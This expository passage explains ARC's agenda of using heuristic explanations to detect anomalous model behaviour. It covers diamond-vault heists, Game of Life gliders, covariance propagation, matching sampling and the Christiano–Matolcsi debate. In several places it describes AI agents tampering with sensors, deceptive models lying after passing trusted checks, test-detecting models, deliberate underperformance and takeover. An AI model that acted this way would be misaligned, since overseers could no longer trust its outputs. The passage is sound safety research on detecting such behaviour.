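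An incomplete explanation also causes false alarms. If a glider forms from colliding debris at step 200 and then travels undisturbed from A to B, the scientists would want to count it, but the first step of the argument fails because the five cells were not in the starting grid. A better estimate would include such gliders. Gliders from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting them, are harder to include if the trusted set contains no guns.

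In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 version of the example, an agent can cheat. It launches gliders from the edge of a 100-by-100 grid with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In every trusted case where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. The agent can produce the same readings by clearing away the debris and sending one glider, or by sending two gliders with the right timing. A planner that ranks actions by the sensor readings would not favor the honest method. Checking the steps of the usual explanation would tell the two methods apart.

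This example is easier than the real problem in two ways. The model simulates the game itself, so ARC knew the right explanation before looking for it, whereas nobody knows in advance how a trained video predictor represents a diamond. The explanation is also a list of events, each of which either happened or didn't. For a neural network, a heuristic argument might track how thousands of activations vary together, and it is less obvious what it means for such an argument to cover a single input. ARC was tentatively optimistic that the idea would work for neural networks, and thought it did for at least one method of estimating how averages and correlations pass through a network.

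### Two heists and a perfect copy

Christiano applies the same test to the vault. Suppose that the predictor simulates the room in physical detail. The usual explanation of why the diamond looks the same in every frame then runs roughly as follows:

1. The diamond is an arrangement of atoms.
2. The arrangement stays the same from one frame to the next.
3. Light reflects off it and into the camera, so each frame matches the last.

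In one heist, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture doesn't change, but step 2 fails because the atoms on the pedestal are arranged differently from the ones before. The frames match only because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and made an object that reflects light in nearly the same way.

In another heist, the robber tampers with the camera instead of leaving a fake. Step 3 then fails, because the camera no longer captures light from the arrangement of atoms on the pedestal. The test therefore flags the faked feed even if the robber never takes the diamond.

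An atom-for-atom replica of the diamond is a harder case. The arrangement of atoms is the same in both frames, so step 2 seems to hold. Christiano argues that the explanation still fails, because its reason for step 2 does not apply. The usual reason is that a diamond's atoms sit in a deep potential well, so small disturbances cannot move them into a different arrangement. Replacing the whole stone is a huge disturbance, and the arrangement survives it only because somebody engineered the swap to preserve it.

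ARC's glider post also concludes that an atomic copy of a strawberry would not count as a strawberry. Its author first thought this was a bug but later became convinced that it was right. Someone who asks an AI to move them would not accept being killed and replaced by a perfect copy at the destination. It is less clear whether the owner of a diamond should mind having it replaced by a perfect copy, but the test does at least distinguish the copy from the original.

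These verdicts depend on how much detail the explanation contains. If step 2 were only that the arrangement is the same in both frames, the perfect replica would pass. Similarly, step 3 as written fails for the screen that relays live footage to the old camera, but it would hold if it were only that the picture depends on the diamond. So with this test, we have to decide which steps belong in the explanation instead of which mechanisms are of the same kind. That is progress if something about the network determines which steps belong, and ARC hopes that a good definition of explanation would settle this.

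Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and keep it on camera for the usual reason. If he is right, one could define "not stealing the diamond" as doing anything that leaves it on camera for that reason. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center post, proposed a heist that gets around this definition. The thief makes a copy of the diamond and forges evidence that the copy is now in the vault and that the owner has covered up the swap. Once the public believes this, the thief sells the copy as the original. The real diamond never moves, and every step of the usual explanation for why it appears on camera still holds.

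The detector only has to establish whether the diamond is on camera for the usual reason, so Steiner's plan does not defeat it. The plan does show that an owner who cares about the diamond's value has to measure more than its appearance in the vault. Christiano says he isn't concerned with the meaning of "stealing". He cares about cases in which people appear to be safe, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to them.

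### Whether the explanation is about diamonds at all

In another comment on the post, Ramana Kumar objected that a mechanistic explanation may no longer be connected to real diamonds. Kumar compared two explanations of the predictions in the trusted set. The first is that there was a diamond in the vault, the cameras worked, and the predictor represented the scene much as a person would. The second is that certain circuits in the network turned the inputs into the predicted pictures. Both are good explanations throughout the trusted set, but on a new input the circuit explanation might still hold when the diamond is gone.

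Kumar describes two ways this might happen. The part of the network that seemed to handle object permanence (the tendency of things to go on existing where they are) might do something else that resembles it on the trusted inputs. Or the explanation might involve an alien concept that matches "diamond" on the trusted inputs but that people would reject if they understood it.

Christiano replied that the detector would search many sub-explanations rather than rely on a single explanation. Each sub-explanation keeps some of the mechanisms and leaves out the others. The detector would check every one that still accounts for nearly all of the behaviour on the trusted set, and raise an alarm if any of these fails to account for the new prediction. An explanation that covers both the quiet nights and the heist therefore would not prevent an alarm, as long as another covers only the quiet nights.

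He was also willing to assume that the network's concepts are as strange as Kumar likes. But he wanted a concrete case that specified what happens in the room to make the diamond look undisturbed, and what kind of circuit produces that picture both on a quiet night and during the heist. He could not think of one, and he tentatively thought that none exists. He worried much less about a predictor that fails to predict a theft, because its developers can train it on the new data.

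In one of two further cases that Vikrant Varma offered, the model has been reasoning deceptively all along, perhaps because it has read ARC's post about anomaly detection, so the deceptive reasoning is part of the usual explanation. Christiano answered that such a model would in effect decide on every input whether to tell the truth, and on the trusted set it would always decide to. A sub-explanation could replace this decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for everything the model did there. When the model later decides to lie about the diamond, the constant gives the wrong output, and the detector raises an alarm. This works only if the model decided to tell the truth throughout the trusted set. If it had already lied successfully a few times there, the constant would no longer account for all of its behaviour, and the alarm would depend on how much unexplained behaviour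 the detector allows.

In Varma's other case, the network has a notion of object permanence that people would not accept, and a very capable robber exploits the difference. Christiano again asked what the notion was and how the network would implement it.

A predictor that draws each frame by copying the one before is a partial example. Copying explains why the picture stays the same on quiet nights, and it equally explains why the picture stays the same when a robber swaps the diamond for a fake. But this predictor would also show a diamond after a crude theft that leaves the pedestal bare, so training on varied footage would correct it. A more accurate predictor would check whether a theft had left a visible gap, and copy the previous frame only if there was none. It would then have different reasons for copying in the two cases, since on quiet nights there was no theft and after a swap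 the fake is good.

Whether the detector catches the swap now depends on how it applies the explanation. If it checks each step, as the scientists do with gliders, it finds that "there was no theft" is false and raises an alarm. If it puts in a constant, as in Christiano's answer to Varma, it replaces the predictor's conclusion about the theft with "no theft". The predictor then still copies the frame and shows a diamond, so the usual explanation appears to cover the case. Christiano's reply to Kumar is stronger under the first method, but the proposal does not yet specify which method to use for neural networks.

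Steiner had a different worry. If a second AI has to judge whether the first is reasoning in the usual way, a third may have to judge the second. Christiano answered that the proposal has no second AI. Finding an explanation, and finding a sub-explanation that covers the trusted set but not the new case, are both problems in NP, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Developers would therefore not have to trust whatever system did the searching. However, this gives them more reason to trust an alarm than a pass. Anyone can check a sub-explanation that fails on the new case, but a case passes when the search finds no such sub-explanation, and a poor search may have missed one.

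### Whether the proposal only redefines knowledge

Kumar also argued, admittedly without much confidence, that nobody could ever show the proposal to be wrong. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly predicts that the diamond will look safe and "knows" that it is not safe, while the usual explanation of safe-looking diamonds still applies. Kumar thought that the last two conditions conflict, since a predictor that knows about the theft cannot be making its prediction in the usual way. The proposal would then solve ELK only by definition, because it would amount to defining "the predictor knows P" as "there is a mechanistic explanation of its outputs that starts from P in its model of the world".

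This is hard to reconcile with Kumar's other objection, that the usual explanation might still hold when the diamond is gone. If that can happen while the predictor knows about the theft, the proposal can fail, so it isn't just a definition. The two objections are compatible only if the predictor never knows about the theft in such cases.

Christiano argued that the proposal is falsifiable because many of its parts could fail in ordinary ways. There may be no suitable notion of explanation, no way to evaluate whether an explanation applies to a single input, or no efficient way to find explanations. The search over sub-explanations might also produce too many false alarms. He conceded that the proposal also rests on a vaguer philosophical claim: if every small heuristic argument that explains the model's behaviour on the trusted set also applies to a new input, the model doesn't know that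 anything strange is happening.

He thought people could look for counterexamples even to this claim. One would be a model that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms although no heuristic argument separates them. They could also drop the word "know" and look for a plausible case in which training produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, and no heuristic argument distinguishes the plan from the usual reason. If researchers built the detector, they could test it on cases of tampering that they had set up themselves.

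The charge of circularity is strongest if a model's explanation is the only evidence of what it knows, but other evidence is available, at least in principle. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief, and the tests that Slocum and colleagues ran on planted falsehoods, do not depend on the usual explanation. If such tests indicated that a predictor represented the diamond as gone, yet the usual explanation covered its prediction, that would be evidence against the philosophical claim. This comparison requires a definition precise enough to settle when an explanation covers a prediction. Christiano accepted that this was the difficulty. He compared the objection to complaining that one cannot evaluate the third step of a plan before knowing how the first step turned out.

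### The proposal in 2026

ARC has still not supplied the definition. In 2022, about a third of its research was on using explanations to detect anomalies. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer, speaking only for himself, writes that the main plan is now to estimate from a network's weights how often it would behave catastrophically, and then to train the network until the estimate is very low. He lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

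Winer finds the idea sensible when it is stated in plain English, but writes that no one has yet turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture or produced serious evidence that it is true. He cannot explain how the method would work, and he doesn't have the impression that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while they try to understand why models do well on their training data. He still thinks the goal is valuable. In his view, a working detector would solve both deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to serve some other goal, and reward hacking, in which it scores well without doing the task its developers intended.

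Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, and his announcement, *Returning to ARC* (2026), mentions the idea only in a footnote. He still believes that explanations of observed regularities will let developers train models according to the causes of those regularities. ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects the hardest part to be finding explanations at all. He puts the chance of being able to find them for neural networks below 50%, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the search for explanations is failing, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. Even if the search succeeds, the detector might raise too many false alarms. An ARC researcher named this among their main worries in the discussion of *Obstacles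 in ARC's agenda*, a critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi.

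## What counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour

The proposed detector compares each new prediction with an explanation of how the model behaves on the trusted set, so it can be no better than that explanation. Many explanations of why a predictor so often shows a safe diamond are true, but most of them would not help detect a theft.

### The training history and the mechanism

A thermostat turns the heating on because a metal strip bends and closes a circuit, and also because its job is to keep the room warm. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld point out in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* that people can explain many natural and artificial things in both ways, by their parts and causal processes or by their functions and goals.

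The Alignment Research Center makes a similar distinction when explaining why the predictor's pictures stay steady. The teleological explanation is that developers trained the predictor to match reality, where a diamond on camera tends to look the same from one moment to the next. The mechanistic explanation describes how the predictor's particular weights produce that pattern of pixels on this distribution of inputs.

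The teleological explanation is true, but it doesn't distinguish normal cases from tampering. Suppose a thief plays a recording of a diamond into the camera. Training has made the predictor good at forecasting what the camera will show, and the camera will show a diamond, so the predictor outputs a diamond. The same explanation applies on a night without a theft. A mechanistic explanation includes the intermediate steps, such as light travelling from the diamond to the lens, and the recording bypasses that step.

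An explanation has to cover a regularity across the whole trusted set, using steps that might turn out to be false outside it. A complete log of the network's arithmetic on one input accounts for its output on that input, but it doesn't qualify, because anyone could write such a log for a heist as easily as for a quiet night. The explanation also has to be specific. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano told Kumar that a heuristic argument has to show which activations are correlated and why those correlations lead to humanlike predictions, rather than just assert that the predictor works.

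A proof would be specific enough, but it would have to rule out every unlikely arrangement of atoms that might dislodge the diamond. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares this to proving that a gas will spread across a room. We expect the gas to spread because nothing organises the molecules to do otherwise, but proving that nothing does is extremely hard. A heuristic argument assumes there is no such structure until someone points some out.

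### Estimates that start from independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, turn this into a rule. If nobody knows of a relation between two quantities X and Y, the default estimate for the average of their product is the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. Likewise, the default estimate for the probability that two events both happen is the product of their probabilities. Anyone who notices a connection can revise the estimate. In the paper's examples, a heuristic argument consists of valid deductions, plus the presumption of independence where those deductions leave gaps.

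The main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Around 10,000, roughly one number in nine is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, about one number in 85 should begin a twin pair. This estimate needs correcting because a prime x is almost always odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, but all the known corrections together raise it by about 30% from its original value.

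The same default fails badly for pairs of primes that differ by one. It again gives about one in 85, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Until someone notices this, the argument leads to a confident and false conclusion. Its probabilities allow for bad luck, but not for a connection that everyone has missed.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator always gives an answer and revises it as arguments come in, unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof. They list six properties a good estimator should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and an irrelevant argument should change nothing. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that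 had all six.

They deliberately did not require that a valid argument always improve the estimate, although that would be an attractive property. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and nobody knows which. The default guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the guess less accurate. Someone who chooses which valid arguments to submit can therefore mislead even an ideal estimator.

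### A camera and a pressure plate

A model small enough to work through by hand shows what such an argument adds to a bare statistic. Suppose the model predicts two readings, one from a camera (c) and one from a pressure plate under the diamond (p), by computing:

c = d + n₁

p = d + n₂

Here d is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't. The terms n₁ and n₂ are noise in the two sensors, unrelated to each other and to the diamond. In the trusted set, the diamond stays in place 60% of the time. Each noise term averages 0 and has a variance of 0.01, so it is typically about 0.1 in size.

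The behaviour to explain is that the two sensors agree. If a reading above 0.5 counts as "diamond", each sensor reports a diamond about 60% of the time. Both report one together about 60% of the time too, because d appears in both equations. If the sensors were independent, this would happen only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

Covariance propagation is a heuristic argument that keeps track of such connections. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their own averages, and it is zero when they are unrelated. A quantity's covariance with itself is its variance. The calculation runs from the model's inputs to its outputs:

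1. The average of d is 0.6, so d is 0.4 above its average 60% of the time and 0.6 below it 40% of the time. Its variance is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
2. The diamond and the two noise terms are unrelated, so every covariance between them is 0.
3. Each reading adds one noise term to d, so Var(c) = Var(p) = 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25.
4. Multiplying out the two sums gives Cov(c, p) = Var(d) + Cov(d, n₂) + Cov(n₁, d) + Cov(n₁, n₂) = 0.24 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.24.

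The correlation between the readings is 0.24 / 0.25, or 0.96. Running the model ten thousand times would give nearly the same figure without showing where it came from. It would also give that figure if one faulty cable drove both sensors and the diamond affected neither. The calculation shows that all of the correlation comes from Var(d), the term for the diamond.

Now suppose a thief takes the diamond and rigs both sensors, so that d = 0, n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 1. Both readings are 1, as they would be on a quiet night. But in the usual explanation, the sensors agree because both readings depend on d, and the noise terms are unrelated. Here d contributes nothing, and the sensors agree because both noise terms rose to ten times their typical size together.

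In a real network the sums are much longer, but the same arithmetic handles them exactly. The nonlinear steps between the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero, are harder because the covariances going into them don't determine the covariances coming out. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes covariance propagation as approximating each layer's activations with a newly fitted multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). This can miss patterns that involve more than two quantities. For example, if two random bits are independent and a third is 1 exactly when they differ, no pair of the three is correlated, yet any two determine the third. Cumulant propagation extends the method to track three-way and higher-order relations too, but takes more computation.

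In 2022, ARC thought that causal scrubbing might fill the same place in its plan as heuristic arguments, and would probably meet similar difficulties. Causal scrubbing, developed by Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tests a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for some behaviour. Where the hypothesis treats activations as interchangeable, researchers replace them with activations from other inputs and check whether the behaviour persists. In the small model, swapping n₁ for its value on another night should leave the sensors in agreement, while swapping the d that feeds the camera should often break the agreement. Unlike heuristic arguments, causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by running the network on a sample of inputs, a difference that later became important to ARC.

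### Matching random sampling

ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The working rule, according to ARC's Mike Winer, is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. The rule applies to the whole network, to single neurons and to any complicated object built from them.

This rule can give strange answers. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are 1,048,576, and a simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0. The network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 computed outputs and keeps the default of 0 for all the others. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator should return 1 only once given that explanation.

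This rule would be a poor way to predict an election, but ARC wants to use it instead of sampling for neural networks because training shapes their weights to produce behaviour that looks good to people, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would still pass a hundred tests. The rule is also sometimes more accurate than sampling. Winer's example is estimating the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of them and −1 if it has an odd number. With no reason to favour either, the default average is 0, which is very nearly right. The average of a random sample of 1,000 numbers would typically be off by about 0.03.

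The matching sampling principle, which ARC has pursued since 2025, is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. For any type of network there should be an estimator, and for any setting of the weights there should be an explanation, called π, that is not much longer than the list of weights. Given π and a tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three conditions:

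- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its squared error is no larger than ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error to expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples.
- It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for instance, the estimator gets about as much computing time as 10,000 runs of the network and must be as accurate as an estimate from those runs. It could meet this requirement trivially if π contained the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for π to list all the answers.

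ARC's argument for the principle uses a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple estimate gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The difference is too large to be chance, so ARC reasons that something about the circuit must account for it. Parts of the circuit may be correlated because they share inputs, in which case π can specify the correlation. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and by luck 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. Then π only has to specify the ten bits, and the estimator can try all the combinations.

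Such an explanation is useful in practice for estimating the probability of very rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, it would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to see the catastrophe once. Someone who knew they were independent could instead estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

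In 2026 Christiano wrote the estimator as G_m(X|π), which estimates a quantity X given an explanation π and a computing budget m. The explanation holds the structure the network has learned, and the computing budget handles the unstructured detail. For a network with random weights, π can be empty, and the estimates improve as m grows. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of about a trillion parameters that would help answer any typical question about the network. A very specific question might need some extra advice, about as long as the question itself.

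The successes so far are mostly with untrained networks, which are useful for checking the mathematics but have no learned behaviour to explain. One of ARC's best results, according to Winer, is an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple layered networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. ARC has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for such networks. By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained.

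### What an estimator would report about a chess program

An explanation π with a trillion parameters would be as unreadable as the network. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a commenter asked what anyone would learn from such an explanation of a chess program. Christiano answered that it should let people predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. It should also help them find positions that violate the assumptions the program's play depends on, but it would not teach anyone the rules of chess.

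Suppose the program has learned to stop playing well in certain positions. The estimator would output a lower chance of winning in those games, say 30% instead of 80%. Christiano says that the word "trying" will never appear in its outputs. A good explanation has to include whatever mechanism normally makes the program win, so the estimate should drop when that mechanism is switched off. Christiano applies the same idea to an AI system that tries to take over. The estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should be much higher once the attempt begins.

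Chess is an easier case than the vault because a chess program that stops trying loses more games. In the vault, successful sensor tampering leaves the camera's picture unchanged, so the estimated chance that the camera will show a diamond is high whether or not the diamond is there. Christiano acknowledges a similar problem for takeovers that nobody would notice even after investigating. He thinks ARC would eventually need a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations.

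ARC planned to fill this gap with mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would first build a catastrophe detector, which examines the model's outputs and flags dangerous ones. They would then train the model to avoid both the outputs that the catastrophe detector flags and those that it approves for an unusual reason. The estimator would show that trained networks can be explained. It is not a substitute for the detector of unusual reasons, which needs an explanation of the network before it can judge any prediction.

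### Whether the explanations exist and can be found

Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC's plan rests on two bets, one of which is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering at one end of the table, or a search algorithm solves 99% of its problems when a rough analysis predicted 1%, people can eventually work out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this kind of belief the no-coincidence principle. Christiano thinks ARC's version is very likely true, and that neural networks differ from other computations only in being more complicated.

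David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, finds the principle dubious but not absurd. He says ARC also believes that the explanation of a surprising mathematical fact is not much longer than its statement. The most worrying possible exception he mentions is the Hadamard conjecture, a short statement about square grids filled with +1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could find no simple heuristic argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. Matolcsi called this an awkward thing for an alignment agenda to depend on.

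The other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. A detector can't use an explanation that would take too long to find. In 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named the difficulty of finding explanations as the main technical risk, but gave an argument for optimism. If an explanation has no more parameters than the model, developers could search for both at the same time. With random search, finding the explanation would take no longer than finding the model. If the search instead improved the model through small changes, each change would need a matching change to the explanation that was no larger. Real training uses gradient descent, which is harder to analyse, but ARC thought the argument could plausibly extend to it.

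Explanations are sometimes longer than what they explain. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a correlation between two cells might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC responds that a pattern such as a glider produces a strong correlation only if it often turns up by chance in the model's own simulation. A search with as much computing power as the simulation should then find it too. ARC presented this as a plausible conjecture without a clear counterexample, and no one has yet proved it for trained networks.

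The newer work includes a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and takes about as long. ARC would accept doubling the cost of training to avoid a catastrophe. The explaining algorithm needs access to the training process because it might be impossible to recover the network's structure from the finished network alone.

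ARC also argues that its goal is modest by the standards of interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Suppose one neuron recorded whether the model believes a person is standing in front of a camera. Researchers who found that neuron would have most of an explanation of why the model predicts a face, and the neuron would be off when the model expects someone to fake the picture. ARC doesn't expect networks to be so tidy, but thinks any method that could find the belief in a messier form would also provide the explanation. If so, ARC depends on much the same progress as other interpretability researchers, though it doesn't need people to understand the explanation.

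### Brute facts, effort and other agents' goals

Matolcsi left ARC because he had come to doubt that its plan could work, and he published his reasons in 2025. Christiano answered them in 2026, after ARC had changed its approach, so some of the answers concern a different plan from the one Matolcsi criticised.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. If someone types "Barack" into a language model, it continues with "Obama". The full reason includes an election, the economic conditions of 2008 and a lot of earlier history, none of which is in the weights. An explanation of the network therefore has to treat the pairing as a brute fact about the training data, or an "empirical regularity". But once ARC accepts some brute facts, it has to say which ones it will accept. If "the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to" also counts as one, a deceptive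 model's good behaviour needs no further explanation and the method fails.

Christiano separates the computation from the data. ARC used to think that even some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, might be brute, meaning accepted without explanation. It now aims to explain everything that follows from the computation alone and to accept brute facts only about an unknown distribution of inputs, preferring simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple regularity that takes up a tiny part of the model's parameters. The claim "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it requires specifying the model. Researchers who look for the simplest facts about the data and derive the model's behaviour from them should therefore have no reason to accept that claim as a brute fact.

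ARC's Winer gives a further reason to treat the data differently. Analysing a network cannot show how often people ask for help with homework rather than with their relationships, so someone has to count. Counting is safe because nobody has optimised the questions people ask to fool researchers, whereas gradient descent may have optimised a model's weights to do so.

This gives a much clearer boundary than ARC had in 2025, but nobody has yet shown that it works on real data. Christiano says ARC could test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do. A preference for simple facts also may not be enough, since training already favours simple models to some degree and that doesn't guarantee honest ones. The explanation would have to account for a model's scheming even where the scheming made no difference to its performance.

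Matolcsi also asked how to direct a search for explanations to the parts of a model that matter. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But a search rewarded for finding such connections might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never used, before it reached the part of the model responsible for deceiving people. ARC calls this problem capacity allocation and had listed it among those it needed to solve. One idea was to start from a catastrophe detector and work backwards to the parts of the model that affect it, but Matolcsi saw no plan for doing so.

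Christiano now thinks that ARC can largely avoid the problem. The explanation π is now supposed to capture all the structure that the model learned, as the model learns it, rather than being aimed at particular questions. The computing budget m covers whatever is left. ARC still has to decide which facts about the data are worth the effort of learning. Christiano wants to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss (the measure of error that training reduces), which he thinks would include at least everything the model itself could have learned. ARC would then not need to decide in advance which parts of a model matter, but it would have to explain the whole model. Christiano agrees that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

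The remaining objection again concerns teleological explanation, which explains events by agents' goals. People constantly rely on such explanations. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop because its staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves, and he doesn't need to know where they buy it. An explanation of why a diamond appears on camera will probably need some steps of this kind. But if the whole explanation is that a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond, it applies whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the sensors. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if the AI hires people or builds another AI to guard the vault and the explanation stops at their goals. Matolcsi never understood which explanations of this kind ARC would accept.

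Christiano agreed with the point about delegation. If an AI builds a second AI, the first will also be uncertain whether the second is aligned, and ARC's methods don't guarantee that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning whatever it builds. ARC would try to help the first AI as it tries to help human researchers. His reply leaves open how much of an explanation may rest on an agent's goals. That matters for the vault even without a second AI, because a predictor has to forecast what guards, thieves and repair staff will do, and they all have goals.

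Tools raise a related difficulty. When a model uses a calculator or searches the internet, its success depends on things outside its weights. Matolcsi asked whether ARC would then be explaining why the model succeeds or only why it believes it will. Christiano answered that ARC wants to explain the actual success, and that the explanation will include learned facts about the environment, such as "typing an expression into the calculator gives the right result". A similar fact about a person is that a certain guard usually locks the door. The explanation could use this fact without mentioning the guard's goals, though it might fail if somebody gave the guard a reason to behave differently.

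### From 10 parameters to 432

In January 2026 ARC's *AlgZoo* released a set of very small networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, to test attempts at understanding networks completely. The networks perform simple tasks on lists of numbers, so an explanation doesn't have to account for brute facts about the world. The task ARC has studied most is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. In *AlgZoo*, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy mechanistically.

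ARC judges an explanation in two ways. It compares the estimate's accuracy with what sampling achieves using the same amount of computing, and it measures the remaining surprise in bits. A check that was equally likely to come out either way adds one bit. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation used to select its weights.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and picks the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. Its choice depends on the difference between two output scores, which follows a different linear formula in each of several input regions. In most regions, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer whenever the two inputs are on the correct side of the line where they are equal. In two regions, the answer is right only because two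 coefficients match to within about one part in 2,048, and the small mismatch makes the network err about once in 13,000 tries. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the accuracy this precisely. The checks on the coefficients add up to about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that produced the network.

Going through the regions one by one works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the work. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands this network.

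The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what some of its 16 hidden neurons do. One roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. Others combine these to compute the largest number excluding one particular item. Using this idea, researchers built a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that is 99% accurate. But 11 of the trained network's neurons are mostly too densely connected to analyse this way, and the errors from the approximations add up. Because the analysis doesn't give a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy, ARC doesn't count it as an explanation, and has challenged other researchers to produce one.

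Most interpretability researchers would probably count those neurons as a success. ARC's stricter standard makes failure easier to see, which helps a detector because tampering could hide in any part of the network that nobody has explained. ARC is still far from meeting that standard for current language models, which have billions or trillions of parameters. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that explaining even the much smaller AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone for ARC. A commenter replied that they had computed the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but they have kept the code private, so outsiders cannot check whether the method meets ARC's standard.

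In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano similarly puts the chance of finding explanations at less than even, although he thinks the history of mathematics gives some reason for optimism. He gives ARC a 10% chance of achieving all three of its most ambitious goals, which are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend the methods to models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. Matolcsi reported in 2025 that his former colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, and put his own estimate at about 0%. He said he would be extremely impressed, and would have some hope for realistic models, if ARC found one method that explained several different networks doing different algorithmic tasks.

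## Dividing credit among several reasons

A trained network is unlikely to have a single usual reason for predicting that the diamond is safe. It may rely on a thousand rules of thumb about why pictures stay the same, and an explanation of its behaviour would have to include most of them. A detector then has to work out which mechanisms account for a new prediction, and which of those to accept.

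In his talk *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC researcher Eric Neyman describes a simple way to apply the usual explanation to a new input. The explanation uses certain features of the model's activations, such as the product of three activations, and ARC would check whether the same features predict the model's success on the new input. This works only if none of the features belongs to a contrived cause, because an explanation that includes tampering also accounts for a faked picture.

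### How tampering gets into the explanation

An explanation of the model's behaviour can include tampering even when the trusted set contains none, because the explanation covers a whole distribution of inputs and the trusted set is only a sample from it. The Alignment Research Center points out that tampering may have some probability under the distribution even if it never occurs in the sample. Suppose people check 10,000 nights and find no tampering, but the predictor would forecast a faked picture on one night in 100,000. A mechanistic estimate of how often the diamond appears safe is computed from the model's weights rather than by counting nights, so a thorough estimate includes a small term for fakes.

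The same thing happens in ARC's Game of Life illustration, where a fuller argument includes three causes of A-B patterns. Gliders cause them on 0.004% of timesteps, coincidence on 0.0001%, and an acorn on 0.000001%. An acorn is a small pattern that spreads outwards and might set off both sensors. A detector that accepted anything the fuller argument covers would accept all three causes.

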